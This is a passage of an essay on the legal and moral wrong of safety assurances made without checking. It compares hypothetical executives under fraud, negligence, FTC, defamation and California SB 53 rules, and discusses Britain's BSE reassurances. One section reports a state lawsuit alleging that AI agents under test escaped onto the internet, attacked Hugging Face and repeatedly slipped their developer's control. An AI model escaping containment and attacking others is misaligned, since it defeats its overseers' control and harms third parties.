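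One widely used definition, from *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical* (1977), requires an extreme departure from ordinary care and a danger of misleading investors that was either known to the defendant or "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it". Unlike Herschell's, this definition depends on how large and obvious the risk was, not on whether the speaker cared about the truth. Dev would probably meet it, since anyone can see that a safety claim nobody has checked may mislead investors. Farah might meet it too if her failure to read the reports was bad enough, even though she believed what she said.

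In 1995, Congress made it harder for investors to win lawsuits over many kinds of forecast by public companies. They generally have to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. If Dev predicted that his company's next system would be safe, he might well escape liability where Carla wouldn't. This is one of the few rules that treat the liar and the indifferent speaker differently, and it favours the indifferent speaker.

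Putting "we believe" in front of a statement doesn't necessarily protect the speaker from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents companies file when they sell shares, the Supreme Court considered a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The Court said that even if the company is sincere, its statement could still mislead investors, because they expect such an opinion to rest on some inquiry. Likewise, an executive who tells investors "we believe our system is safe" invites them to expect that the company has tested it.

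### When carelessness is enough

Farah's listeners may have a claim against her even if she committed no fraud. The *Restatement* allows people to recover financial losses from someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business. Its separate rule for physical injuries caused by carelessly supplied false information matters more for many safety assurances.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California case, Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, slipped on her kitchen floor and was hurt. The magazine had told readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. She alleged that its publisher had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. Although the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes, the court allowed her to sue it for negligent misrepresentation, a claim that didn't require her to show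 what anyone at the magazine believed.

The label for this wrong varies by jurisdiction. A section of California's Civil Code dating from 1872 defines deceit to include a false statement by someone who has no reasonable ground for believing it, which is almost the same test that the House of Lords rejected. The same words, said in the same state of mind, could therefore make Farah liable for a form of deceit in San Francisco but at most for negligence in London. Even in California, courts usually call her wrong negligent misrepresentation and punish it less severely than intentional fraud.

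### Failing to look and refusing to look

American defamation law draws the most careful distinction between speakers who don't check whether a statement is true and speakers who avoid checking, although safety assurances rarely defame anyone. Since 1964, public officials who sue over a false statement have had to prove that the speaker knew it was false or acted with "reckless disregard" of whether it was. The Supreme Court set this high standard to protect criticism of the government.

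In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a candidate in Louisiana read out on television a union member's false allegation that a deputy sheriff had taken money, without checking it. The Supreme Court held that failing to investigate, even when a prudent person would have, was not enough to show reckless disregard. The deputy had to show that the candidate "in fact entertained serious doubts as to the truth of his publication". The Court acknowledged the objection that this test rewards ignorance, but accepted this to protect free debate.

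The serious doubt test fits indifference poorly. Dev had no doubts because he never considered whether his statement was true, so a strict reading would put him in a better position than an executive who worried about her results and spoke anyway. The Court limited this problem by giving examples of speakers who can't claim good faith, including one who invents a story. A court could treat Dev's line as invented, since he based it only on what sounded good to him. Farah is more likely to escape liability, unless the engineer who questioned her confidence actually made her doubt her claim.

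*Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) involved a newspaper in Hamilton, Ohio, that supported the sitting judge in a local election. The paper reported a woman's claim that his challenger, Daniel Connaughton, had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip for helping with damaging allegations. Several people told the paper the claim was false. The paper never interviewed the sister, who was best placed to confirm or deny it, and nobody there listened to a tape Connaughton had supplied. The Court repeated that a failure to investigate isn't enough by itself, but said that "the purposeful avoidance of the truth is in a different category". It upheld the verdict for Connaughton.

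The difference lies in why the speaker didn't check. A reporter who forgets to call a witness is careless, but one who doesn't call because he expects her to contradict the story already suspects that it is false. An executive who leaves a test report unopened could be doing either, or could, like Dev, not care what it contains. *Harte-Hanks* addresses the first two possibilities but offers little guidance on the third.

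### Having grounds before making the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, has a rule that largely does not depend on the advertiser's state of mind. In a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment that Pfizer had advertised as anaesthetising nerves, the FTC decided that a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about a product before making it. The FTC dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but kept the rule and restated it in a policy statement in the 1980s.

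The FTC's reasoning resembles Herschell's, but it concerns a company's grounds for a claim rather than its belief in the claim. Consumers assume that a company making an objective claim has evidence to support it, so a company without such evidence misleads them about having it, even if it believes the claim. How much support the company needs depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of evidence, such as a clinical trial, the company must have that evidence.

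Dev and Farah both break this rule, and so does Carla, because failed tests are no basis for saying that a system is safe. Ben doesn't break it, although his claim was false. The rule also covers unsupported claims that happen to be true, whereas deceit requires a false statement. Evidence found after the company has advertised doesn't normally cure the breach.

The FTC's policy statement requires a firm to "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis for its claims. Julia possessed excellent evidence, but in one sense she didn't rely on it, since she would have said the same thing without it. The FTC seems very unlikely to pursue her on that ground when she has many good tests on file.

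The FTC has applied these principles to AI. In 2024 it took action against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based scanners to schools, over claims about how well the scanners detect weapons. In the settlement, Evolv agreed not to make unsupported claims of this kind. But the rule covers marketing, so it applies more clearly to a claim on a product page than to an executive's reply to a journalist. It also covers only objective claims. A court might treat "Our system is safe" as an objective claim, or dismiss it as puffery, as one judge did with Vale's talk of "zero harm".

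### California's clause on catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, added by SB 53, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as roughly a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack or a loss of control. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and must not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow it.

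The clause exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions, as directors did under the 1890 Act. If the four executives' companies were covered and their assurances concerned catastrophic risk, Ben would be protected because he believed his false statement and had checked it properly. Farah would not be protected, because her statement was sincere but not reasonable. Carla and Dev could meet neither condition.

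The word "misleading" extends the clause to some true statements. Hana's remarks about founding values and board meetings were all true, but they could break the rule if they led people to think that a dangerous model was safe. Dev's assurance might break it even if his system is safe, because he arguably implied that the company had assessed the risk when, as far as he knew, it hadn't.

What "good faith" adds is less clear. Suppose Julia's statement turned out to be false because of a hidden fault, although she believed it and her checks made it reasonable. The exception protects her if good faith means honest belief, but it may not if good faith means an honest attempt to tell people the truth, because she was only trying to make a sale. No court appears to have interpreted the phrase in this clause. Honest belief seems the more likely meaning, because Herschell and most later judges have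 understood honesty that way.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators added the exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Without the exception, even Ben would have been at risk. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* considers the danger that the clause gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk, but concludes that it does more good than harm as long as companies must publish enough detail anyway. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities. That should help outsiders answer Stein-Perlman's question to OpenAI about which results would have changed its conclusion, but only if the thresholds are specific.

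### Whether anyone has enforced it

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under it (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025 (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025), but a president can't repeal a state statute by order. A draft House bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November 2026.

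California does not appear to have announced any penalty under the false-statement clause. Its closest case is a lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

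The state's main allegation about truthfulness concerns OpenAI's assurances to the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, these statements were misleading, and in the weeks before the attack OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had got out. Someone who ignores a sign has seen it, while someone who misses it may have been careless or may never have looked. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's account, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

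OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that since July OpenAI has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The front page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and "unlawful" can include breaches of other statutes. "Fraudulent" has a looser meaning there than in *Derry*, since California's courts require only that a practice be likely to deceive the public. The state can therefore win without proving what anyone at OpenAI believed. The penalty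 is up to $2,500 for each violation.

Florida took a wider approach when it sued OpenAI in June 2026. The state contends that the company released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. If OpenAI also assured people that ChatGPT was safe, the state would be accusing it of something close to what Dev did. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and gross negligence among the ten counts. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Lawyers commonly plead fraud and negligence as alternatives before they have seen the other side's documents.

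### A third wrong, or a share of two

The table shows who would break each rule if every system except Ana's were unsafe, each assurance were of a kind the rule covers, and somebody had relied on it and suffered a loss. Farah is added for comparison. The defamation row applies that law's test by analogy.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit, under *Derry v. Peek* | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, if the court accepts that she believed it |
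| *Restatement*, section 526 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only if she knew she lacked the grounds she implied |
| Securities fraud | No | No | Yes | Probably | Only if her lapse was extreme and the danger obvious |
| Defamation's "reckless disregard" | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the court treats his line as invented | Only if she had serious doubts |
| Negligent misrepresentation | No | No | Yes, though fraud fits better | Yes | Yes |
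| FTC's reasonable-basis rule | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53's false-statement clause | No | No, because of the exception | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these rules creates a separate wrong for Dev. The rules on fraud mostly treat him like Carla, and the rules that require care or evidence group him with both Carla and Farah. Judges have long recognised indifference as a distinct state of mind, and Herschell listed it separately, but he did so to explain why it counts as fraud.

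This division suits what courts have to do. Someone who lost money by relying on an assurance has lost the same amount whether the speaker disbelieved it or never thought about whether it was true, and the judges in *Edgington* could compensate the lender without agreeing on which had happened. A third category would require claimants to prove the difference that is hardest to see from outside. Frankfurt instead wanted to understand what the two kinds of speaker are doing, so the courts' decision to group them together is weak evidence against his distinction.

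The division leaves some people out. Julia breaks none of the rules, unless a court reads "good faith" or "rely upon" unusually strictly, because each rule is satisfied by some combination of belief, care and evidence, and she has all three. The rules also barely address an indifferent process like the one at Noor's company, where everyone was sincere and the engineers' doubts never reached the press office. Fraud is hard to prove there because each speaker believed the statement. Negligence and the FTC's rule fit better, since a court or regulator can ask what the company should have checked without first deciding whose state of mind matters.

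## What is wrong with an unchecked assurance that turns out to be true?

Someone who sues for fraud or negligence usually has to show that a statement was false and that she lost something by relying on it. Suppose a buyer can show neither. Olga, who runs a clinic, asks Dev whether his system is safe, and he gives her his usual assurance that it is. She buys the system because of his answer. It is safe and works for ten years without hurting anyone. Then a former employee tells her that Dev had never asked about the tests and would have said the same thing whatever they had shown. Olga is angry, but it isn't obvious what she can complain about, since Dev told her the truth and sold her a good product.

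Olga can't complain that what Dev said was false. Kotzee describes a job applicant who doesn't care what the company makes and fills the interview with management truisms, such as "failing to plan is planning to fail". The applicant is bullshitting, though everything he says is true as far as it goes. Kotzee concludes that such speakers break the rule that one should assert only what one believes, and Dev may well have broken it too. But people can break a rule of language without wronging anybody, as when they make a grammatical mistake, so we still need to explain why breaking this one mattered to Olga.

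### What Dev hid from her

Frankfurt's answer is that Dev deceived Olga about what he was doing. Ten years of safe operation don't change this, because Olga still falsely believed that Dev's answer depended on something he had learned about the tests.

Still, people often hide their indifference. A barber who asks about a customer's holiday may not care about the answer, and few customers would feel wronged if they found out. Olga minds because she was relying on what Dev faked, whereas the customer wasn't relying on the barber's curiosity. Frankfurt identifies what Dev hid, but he still has to explain why hiding it wronged her. As *The Wrong of Bullshit* points out, he later added that a bullshitter hides his indifference to manipulate people. That would explain the wrong in many sales pitches, but it fits Dev badly, because he just liked the sound of his line and wasn't trying to manipulate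 Olga.

### A guarantee with nothing behind it

Philosophers who study testimony, meaning what people learn from each other's word, offer a better explanation. In 1946 J. L. Austin compared saying "I know" to making a promise. If someone makes a promise, others can rely on it to make promises of their own. Similarly, if someone says he knows something, his listener can pass it on as known. Austin added that a speaker who says it "lightly" may be responsible for getting the listener into trouble.

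Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend the assurance view. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Moran argues that believing a speaker is different from believing a statement. A footprint is evidence whether or not anyone meant to leave it, but a speaker who tells someone something gives a different kind of reason to believe it, because she openly takes responsibility for its being true. Lord Herschell's view that a speaker warrants his own belief is a related idea in law. Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker.

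In Hinchman's example, a woman tells a man who plainly needs the time that it is noon. He slights her if he acts as though she had given him no reason to think so. If he had only overheard her, he could ignore her words without slighting anyone. He also wouldn't slight her if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because then he would be doubting the watch. The woman takes on an obligation too. If he accepts her word and somebody challenges him, he can ask her for a reason. If she has none, she has culpably misled him.

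Suppose Olga's board asks how she knows the system is safe, and she says that Dev told her. Normally that is a respectable answer, because it refers the board to someone who should be able to explain. But if the board had phoned Dev, he would have had no explanation to give. Olga might also have felt it was rude to ask for the test reports once Dev had given his word.

Dev could object that he guaranteed the truth of his statement, and it was true. Someone who promises to be at the station at noon, forgets, and happens to be there anyway has arguably kept the promise. If Dev took responsibility only for the truth, as Moran's wording suggests, he seems to have met that responsibility by luck. Hinchman's version handles the objection better, because his speaker also owes the listener a reason. Dev's assurance is somewhat like a policy from an insurance company with no money to pay claims. A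 customer whose house never burns down loses nothing by the company's fraud, but she never had the cover she paid for. Olga likewise wanted someone to stand behind the claim before anyone knew whether it would turn out to be true.

How empty Dev's guarantee was depends on what evidence his engineers had. If they had excellent results in files he never opened, he could have sent the board to them, and Olga's complaint would be against him more than against his company.

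A guarantee can be empty even when the speaker is neither lying nor indifferent to the truth. Farah, who trusts her gut, has no better reason to offer than Dev has. Hinchman (2012), in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?*, suggests a difference between them. He observes that a person who trusts a speaker relies both on the speaker's view of the facts and on his attitude to her reliance on him. If Farah would have kept quiet had she felt that her system was dangerous, then she cared that Olga depended on her for the truth, whereas Olga's dependence made no difference to Dev.

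Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, asks why an assurance should give a listener reason to believe it, when speakers also lie and say things they have no authority to back up. He answers that the reason comes from the listener's trust. If he is right, Olga had reason to believe Dev's line only because she trusted him.

This also helps with Julia's case. Her checks were thorough, so she can give any reason the hospital might ask for, and her guarantee isn't empty. But the hospital trusted her to tell it if the results were bad, and she wouldn't have, so it has a small complaint. It has little reason to return the system, but it should 
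not simply take Julia's word next time.

*Bullshit Advertising* reaches a similar conclusion from Kant's ethics. In Johnson's account of Kant, lying uses people as mere means, because nobody consents to be lied to. A liar also deliberately gives people false information when they need true information to choose rationally. This argument doesn't seem to apply to Olga, since Dev's information was true. But Johnson thinks an indifferent speaker disrespects people by caring more about something else, such as a sale, than about what they need to choose rationally. Dev's priorities were the same whether or not his system was safe. Johnson considers an indifferent speaker less vicious than a liar.

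### A risk she would have looked into

Olga might also complain that Dev exposed her to a risk she didn't know about. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 new systems like his are safe. Ana's checks pass all 80 and catch 18 of the 20 unsafe ones, and she says "safe" only if a system passes. When she says it, the chance that the system is safe is 80 in 82, or about 98%. Dev says "safe" about all 100, so when he says it, the chance is still 80%. Olga couldn't tell the two executives apart, so she thought her risk was about 2% when Dev's assurance had left it at 20%. If he had said "I don't know", she could have hired a tester or bought from Ana.

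Harris's contractor, who throws material off a roof without looking, is careless even if it lands on an empty pavement. Harris also describes a colleague who says, without knowing, that a dish contains no peanut oil. If we change the example so that the colleague happens to be right, a guest with an allergy would still be furious to learn that he hadn't known. On this view, Dev gambled with the safety of Olga's patients when the decision should have been hers.

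Philosophers disagree about whether exposing someone to a risk that comes to nothing harms her. Even if it doesn't, Dev took away a decision Olga would have wanted to make. This complaint doesn't apply if she would have bought the system anyway without testing it. It also isn't specific to indifference, since Farah may expose her customers to the same risk and Carla exposes hers to a much larger one. The complaint therefore treats Dev's wrong as carelessness, which is what Harris thinks it is.

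By the same arithmetic, Julia's word alone is worth no more than Dev's, because she would also have said "safe" about all 100 systems. The hospital's protection came from her test results, not from anything she told it.

### Damage to everyone else's assurances

Another complaint is that Dev makes it harder for people to rely on each other's word. Kotzee notes that communication works only if most people speak honestly most of the time, because nobody would listen in a world where everyone always lied. Johnson quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that even an unintentional departure from the truth weakens "the trustworthiness of human assertion", and that social well-being depends on this trustworthiness more than on anything else.

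Johnson uses Mill in a utilitarian argument, which judges an act by its expected consequences. An indifferent speaker's statements are less likely to be false than a liar's, so Johnson expects them to do less harm. But usually only the speaker can expect to gain from these statements, and they reduce trust as lies do. He adds that bullshit is in one way more insidious than lies, because it is harder to recognise and so people defend themselves against it less well.

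It is hard to see how one lucky assurance damages trust. Dev's statement was true, and until the former employee spoke up, Olga's experience gave her more reason to trust executives. But indifferent speakers can make assurances less reliable even while people go on trusting them. Suppose half of all executives are like Ana and half like Dev, and each group launches 100 systems. Ana's group vouches for 82 systems, of which 80 are safe. Dev's group vouches for all 100, of which 80 are safe. Of the 182 assurances, 160 are true, or about 88%. A listener who knows this but can't tell the groups apart should trust Ana less than she deserves, even though she paid for the tests.

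So Ana and the public both have a complaint against people like Dev. But this doesn't explain why Olga in particular feels wronged, and it doesn't distinguish people like Dev from liars, who do the same damage.

### Which complaints are about indifference?

The table shows what Olga could complain about if she had bought from each of four executives and all their systems had turned out to be safe.

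| Complaint | Carla, who lied | Dev, who never asked | Farah, who trusted her gut | Julia, who would have said it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker wasn't trying to tell Olga the truth, though she depended on it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The speaker hid this | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The speaker had no good reason to offer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Olga ran a risk she would have looked into | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
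| Assurances in general became less reliable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The complaints about missing reasons and unexamined risk also apply to Farah, so they explain what is wrong with carelessness. Only the first two complaints distinguish Dev from her. Those two apply to Carla as well, but Carla also tried to make Olga believe something that Carla herself thought was false. The wrong in indifference therefore seems to be a part of lying that can occur without the rest. Julia's case shows how slight this wrong can be on its own. Dev's case is more serious because he also had no grounds for what he said.

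### When reassurance is kind or necessary

Some philosophers think that speaking without regard for the truth is often harmless or even good. Johnson discusses Scott Kimbrough, who argues that civility consists largely of bullshit, such as an apology made to restore peace without caring whether it is sincere. Kimbrough also defends bullshit in advertising, because sellers have a job to do and the people they take in are lazy "suckers". Johnson replies that this would also excuse liars, that children and people without a good education don't deserve the insult, and that duping a fool is still wrong. The charge of laziness also doesn't fit Olga, since she asked. The defence works better for apologies, because people rarely base important decisions on whether a routine apology is heartfelt.

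Harris's two stronger examples are the father who tells his grieving daughter about an afterlife and an undercover agent who must pose as an expert in a field she has never studied. Both hide their indifference to the truth, and Harris thinks both may be justified because compassion or the need to protect people can outweigh truthfulness.

The daughter, whose dog has died, wants comfort, and she won't base any decision on what her father says about heaven. Kotzee observes that people often say "everything will be all right in the end" on blind faith, but aren't bullshitting if they say it seriously. But suppose the daughter picks berries on the way home and asks whether she can eat them. If her father says yes to cheer her up, without knowing what they are, his kindness doesn't excuse him, because she will eat them.

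The agent's targets do rely on her, and may make serious decisions because of what she invents. Her excuse is that national security outweighs their claim to the truth, but this covers only the people she has to deceive. If she is posing as a doctor and a neighbour asks her about his chest pains, she can't make up an answer.

Harris suggests we should be suspicious of people whose indifference to the truth comes from callousness or the hope of private gain. Harris also suggests that people who have at least tacitly assured others that they care about the truth, such as teachers, experts and political leaders, shouldn't bullshit them without a strong reason.

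An official who wants to prevent panic may think he has such a reason. A theatre manager, for example, might smell smoke without knowing where it is coming from. If he says, "There is no danger, please walk to the exits," he is probably doing the right thing, because a stampede could kill people and nobody stays in danger because of his words. If he says, "There is no danger, please stay in your seats," the audience members risk their lives by relying on a claim he doesn't know to be true.

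### Britain's assurances about beef

Vets identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease, in British cattle in 1986, and the government had years to consider what to say about it. Scientists at first expected BSE to behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that doesn't infect people. In 1989 an expert working party judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. The government banned brains, spinal cords and some other offal from human food, and ministers told the public that beef was safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger on camera. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

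An official inquiry into Britain's handling of mad cow disease reported in October 2000, after two and a half years of work. It found that the government had not deliberately lied but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*. Ministers and civil servants had wanted to prevent a consumer panic and protect beef exports, and their reassurances often had little basis in fact. The newspaper quotes a description of this policy as "sedation".

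The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) explains how the government misled people without lying to them. The government never told the public that its view of the risk to humans had changed, although it didn't conceal the growing evidence that BSE might not behave like scrapie. Some statements also left out the important condition that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses followed the precautions. (In 1995, inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat.) The public therefore took the assurances to mean that people couldn't catch BSE at all, and the inquiry thought this was a significant reason they felt betrayed in 1996.

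The ministers resemble Ivan, who sounded surer than he was, more than they resemble Dev. They had expert advice behind them, and one offered beef to his daughter, which he would hardly have done if he thought it was dangerous. But their message stayed much the same as the evidence grew more worrying, as one would expect if its main purpose was to keep people calm.

If the ministers had been lucky and BSE had never infected anyone, their assurances would have been true and few people would have felt betrayed. But parents would still have had much the same complaint as Olga, because they would have decided what to feed their children without knowing that the risk now looked greater, or that it depended on how carefully slaughterhouses worked.

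The argument from panic also assumes that the government had to choose between reassuring people and frightening them. Harris describes a teacher who can't answer a student's question and is tempted to make something up to protect her authority. She could admit she doesn't know and come back to the question in a later class. The government could have said that it still thought beef was safe if slaughterhouses removed the dangerous parts, that scientists had become less sure of this, and that it would report what they learned. Some people would have stopped eating beef, but the campaign didn't protect exports for long either. The European Union banned British beef a week after the 1996 announcement.

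A safety assurance differs from comfort in what the listener will do with it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether learning, before she acts, that the speaker hasn't checked would change what she decides about a risk to herself or to people in her care. If it would, the speaker owes her either his grounds or an admission that he has none, and only a reason as strong as the agent's could excuse him from giving either. The grieving daughter would be sadder to learn that her father was guessing, but she has no such decision to make. The theatre audience would still walk to the exits. Olga, however, would have asked to see the tests, and a parent in 1990 might have bought chicken instead of beef.

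## Is an indifferent assurance worse or less bad than a lie or an honest mistake?

Olga bought Dev's system on his word and had a fair complaint when she learned that he had never checked it. She would have had a stronger one against Carla, who would also have hidden a danger she knew about. Yet Frankfurt called speech like Dev's a greater enemy of the truth than lying. Both judgements could be right, because "worse" can refer to how much blame the speaker deserves, how much the assurance damages trust, how little it tells listeners, or how hard it is to correct afterwards. The executives rank in a different order on each of these four measures.

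### Does indifference spoil a person's grip on the facts?

Frankfurt gave two reasons for ranking bullshit as worse than lying. The first is that a liar at least responds to the truth and is "to that extent respectful of it". The second is that bullshitting weakens the habit of attending to the facts, while lying doesn't.

The first reason is little to Carla's credit. Her respect was the kind a burglar shows an alarm by studying it before cutting its wires. Her customers gained nothing from her close attention to the tests, because she used it to hide the results from them.

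The second reason is a prediction that bullshitting dulls a person's ability to find out what is true, which Reitsma finds far-fetched. People who mislead for a living have a strong incentive to stay sharp, because they need to know what their audience will believe. He adds that any such damage would first harm the bullshitter, who would make worse decisions for himself, so it is an odd reason to call his speech a wrong against others. He does know a few people who have talked their way through life so often that they seem out of practice at finding things out.

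Reitsma's second point is weaker when applied to a company leader, because other people depend on a leader to know the facts. If Dev gets used to talking about safety without asking about the tests, he may also stop asking about them before he approves a launch.

There is little evidence on this. Littrell reports in PsyPost's *New study suggests you can bullshit some bullshitters* that people who often bullshit to impress or persuade others are more likely to fall for misleading information. That fits Frankfurt's prediction, but the causation could run the other way, since people who can't tell sense from nonsense will probably pass on more nonsense.

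Lying may also weaken a person's sense of what is true. In Polage's (2017) *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, participants tried to convince researchers that made-up events had happened to them. Telling such a lie raised their own belief in the event more than planning to tell it did. After a year of telling reporters that her system is safe, Carla may partly believe it. Frankfurt's contrast between the two habits therefore looks like a difference of degree at most, though neither finding compares them directly.

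### How much is a speaker's word worth afterwards?

Frankfurt noticed that people usually meet bullshit with "an impatient or irritated shrug" but feel violated by a lie. He left readers to work out why. The philosopher Jonathan Webber thinks people are right to react more strongly to lies, because lying destroys more of a speaker's credibility.

Webber's *Liar!* (2013) begins with the difference between what a speaker says outright and what she leads listeners to infer. His example is a British television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former home secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times within two minutes, and Howard avoided answering each time. Howard was obviously trying to mislead, but he wouldn't lie, and Webber thinks this may even have given viewers more reason to trust what he says outright. On this view, the journalist to whom Hana spoke only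 of founding values can still ask her a direct question and believe the answer.

A person caught lying loses credibility both in what she says and in what she implies. Listeners work out what a speaker implies by assuming she is cooperating with them, and a cooperative speaker doesn't normally say things she doesn't believe.

Webber places indifferent assertion between the two. People who take a speaker at her word may be assuming either of two things:

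- she says only what she believes to be true; or
- she doesn't say what she believes to be false.

Carla violated both assumptions, but Dev violated only the first. Webber concludes that people who find Dev out can still trust him not to contradict what he knows, whereas "we cannot trust the liar at all". We should therefore condemn lying most, indifferent assertion less and misleading least if everything else is equal, but often it isn't. For example, Webber thinks bullshit medical advice is worse than a lie that keeps a surprise party secret.

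Webber's argument assumes that Dev wouldn't say something he believed was false. This follows partly from how Webber classifies statements. He accepts that Frankfurt's bullshitter may say things he disbelieves, but counts those statements as lies and considers only the ones the speaker neither believes nor disbelieves. That is a reasonable way to classify statements, but Olga wants to know what kind of speaker Dev is. In Frankfurt's account, the bullshitter sees no reason to withhold a statement just because it is false. The former employee told Olga that Dev would have said the same thing whatever the tests had shown, even if he had read that they failed, so he avoided lying only because he never looked at the results.

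The assumption fits Kirsten better, since nobody can yet tell whether her system is safe in the long run. If she would have refused to call it safe after seeing a failed test, people who discover her indifference can still trust her not to contradict what she knows. An indifferent speaker's remaining credibility therefore depends on whether he would have refused to lie, which people can rarely tell from a single statement.

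*The Bullshitting Frequency Scale* (Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang, 2020) introduced a twelve-item questionnaire that asks how often people do things like pretend to know about a topic or dodge an awkward question. In four studies, the first of which analysed answers from 361 people, those who reported more bullshitting tended to score lower on honesty and sincerity. This suggests that many of them are also willing to lie. But the questionnaire also measured something distinct from lying, so frequent bullshitters aren't simply liars. The results depend on what people were willing to report about themselves, and some people dodge questions precisely because they don't want to lie.

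Webber also suggests how to challenge someone like Dev. Asking whether his statement is true is useless, since he can just repeat the assurance. Asking whether he believes it is harder for him to answer, because if he says yes without believing it, he becomes a liar. Webber notes that the shortest form of this challenge is "Bullshit!" The challenge works only on speakers who mind becoming liars, and Dev might say "Of course I believe it" because that sounds good too. A journalist would do better to ask which test results he has seen. Dev would then have to name some, admit that he hasn't seen any, or dodge the question in a way she would notice.

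### What does a listener learn from the word "safe"?

Suppose the journalist knows that 90% of new systems of a certain kind are safe. A careful executive has every system checked before she speaks, but the checks are imperfect, so she says "safe" about 95% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, she vouches for 855 of the 900 safe ones and 10 of the 100 unsafe ones. Her assurance is true in 855 cases out of 865, so hearing it should raise the journalist's confidence that a system is safe from 90% to 98.8%.

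A second executive says "safe" about all 1,000, so his assurance leaves her confidence at 90%, just as Dev's assurance didn't change Olga's risk. This is true whether he never looks at the results, like Dev, or reads them all and says "safe" regardless, as a liar might.

An assurance is evidence of safety to the extent that the speaker is more likely to say "safe" when the system is safe than when it isn't. The careful executive says it 95% of the time when the system is safe and 10% of the time when it isn't, which makes it 9.5 times as likely in the first case. The liar and the indifferent speaker are each just as likely to say it in either case, so their assurances give no information about whether the system is safe.

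Ben's false assurance was an honest mistake. If his checks are as good as the careful executive's, it is one of the 10 in 865 assurances that turn out wrong. The journalist was right to become more confident because of it, even though it misled her. She would be foolish to stop listening to people who check as carefully as Ben, though she would lose nothing by ignoring Dev.

If half of all executives never check and a listener can't tell which ones, the word "safe" should raise her confidence only to 94.1% (1,755 true assurances out of 1,865). This increase is less than half of what a careful executive's word should give her, and the loss is the same whether the other half are liars or don't care.

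### What is there to discover?

Carla and Dev are equally uninformative until somebody investigates them. After that, they differ greatly because only Carla has a finding.

In the same example, the careful check fails 90 of the 100 unsafe systems and wrongly fails 45 of the 900 safe ones. A system that has failed therefore has a 45 in 135 chance of being safe, or 33%. If the journalist believed Carla's assurance and then obtained the failed result from Carla's files, her confidence that the system is safe should fall from 98.8% to 33%. If she believed Dev's assurance just as firmly and then learned that he never checked, her confidence in his system should fall only to 90%, where it was before he spoke. His assurance was worthless, and his system still has to be tested.

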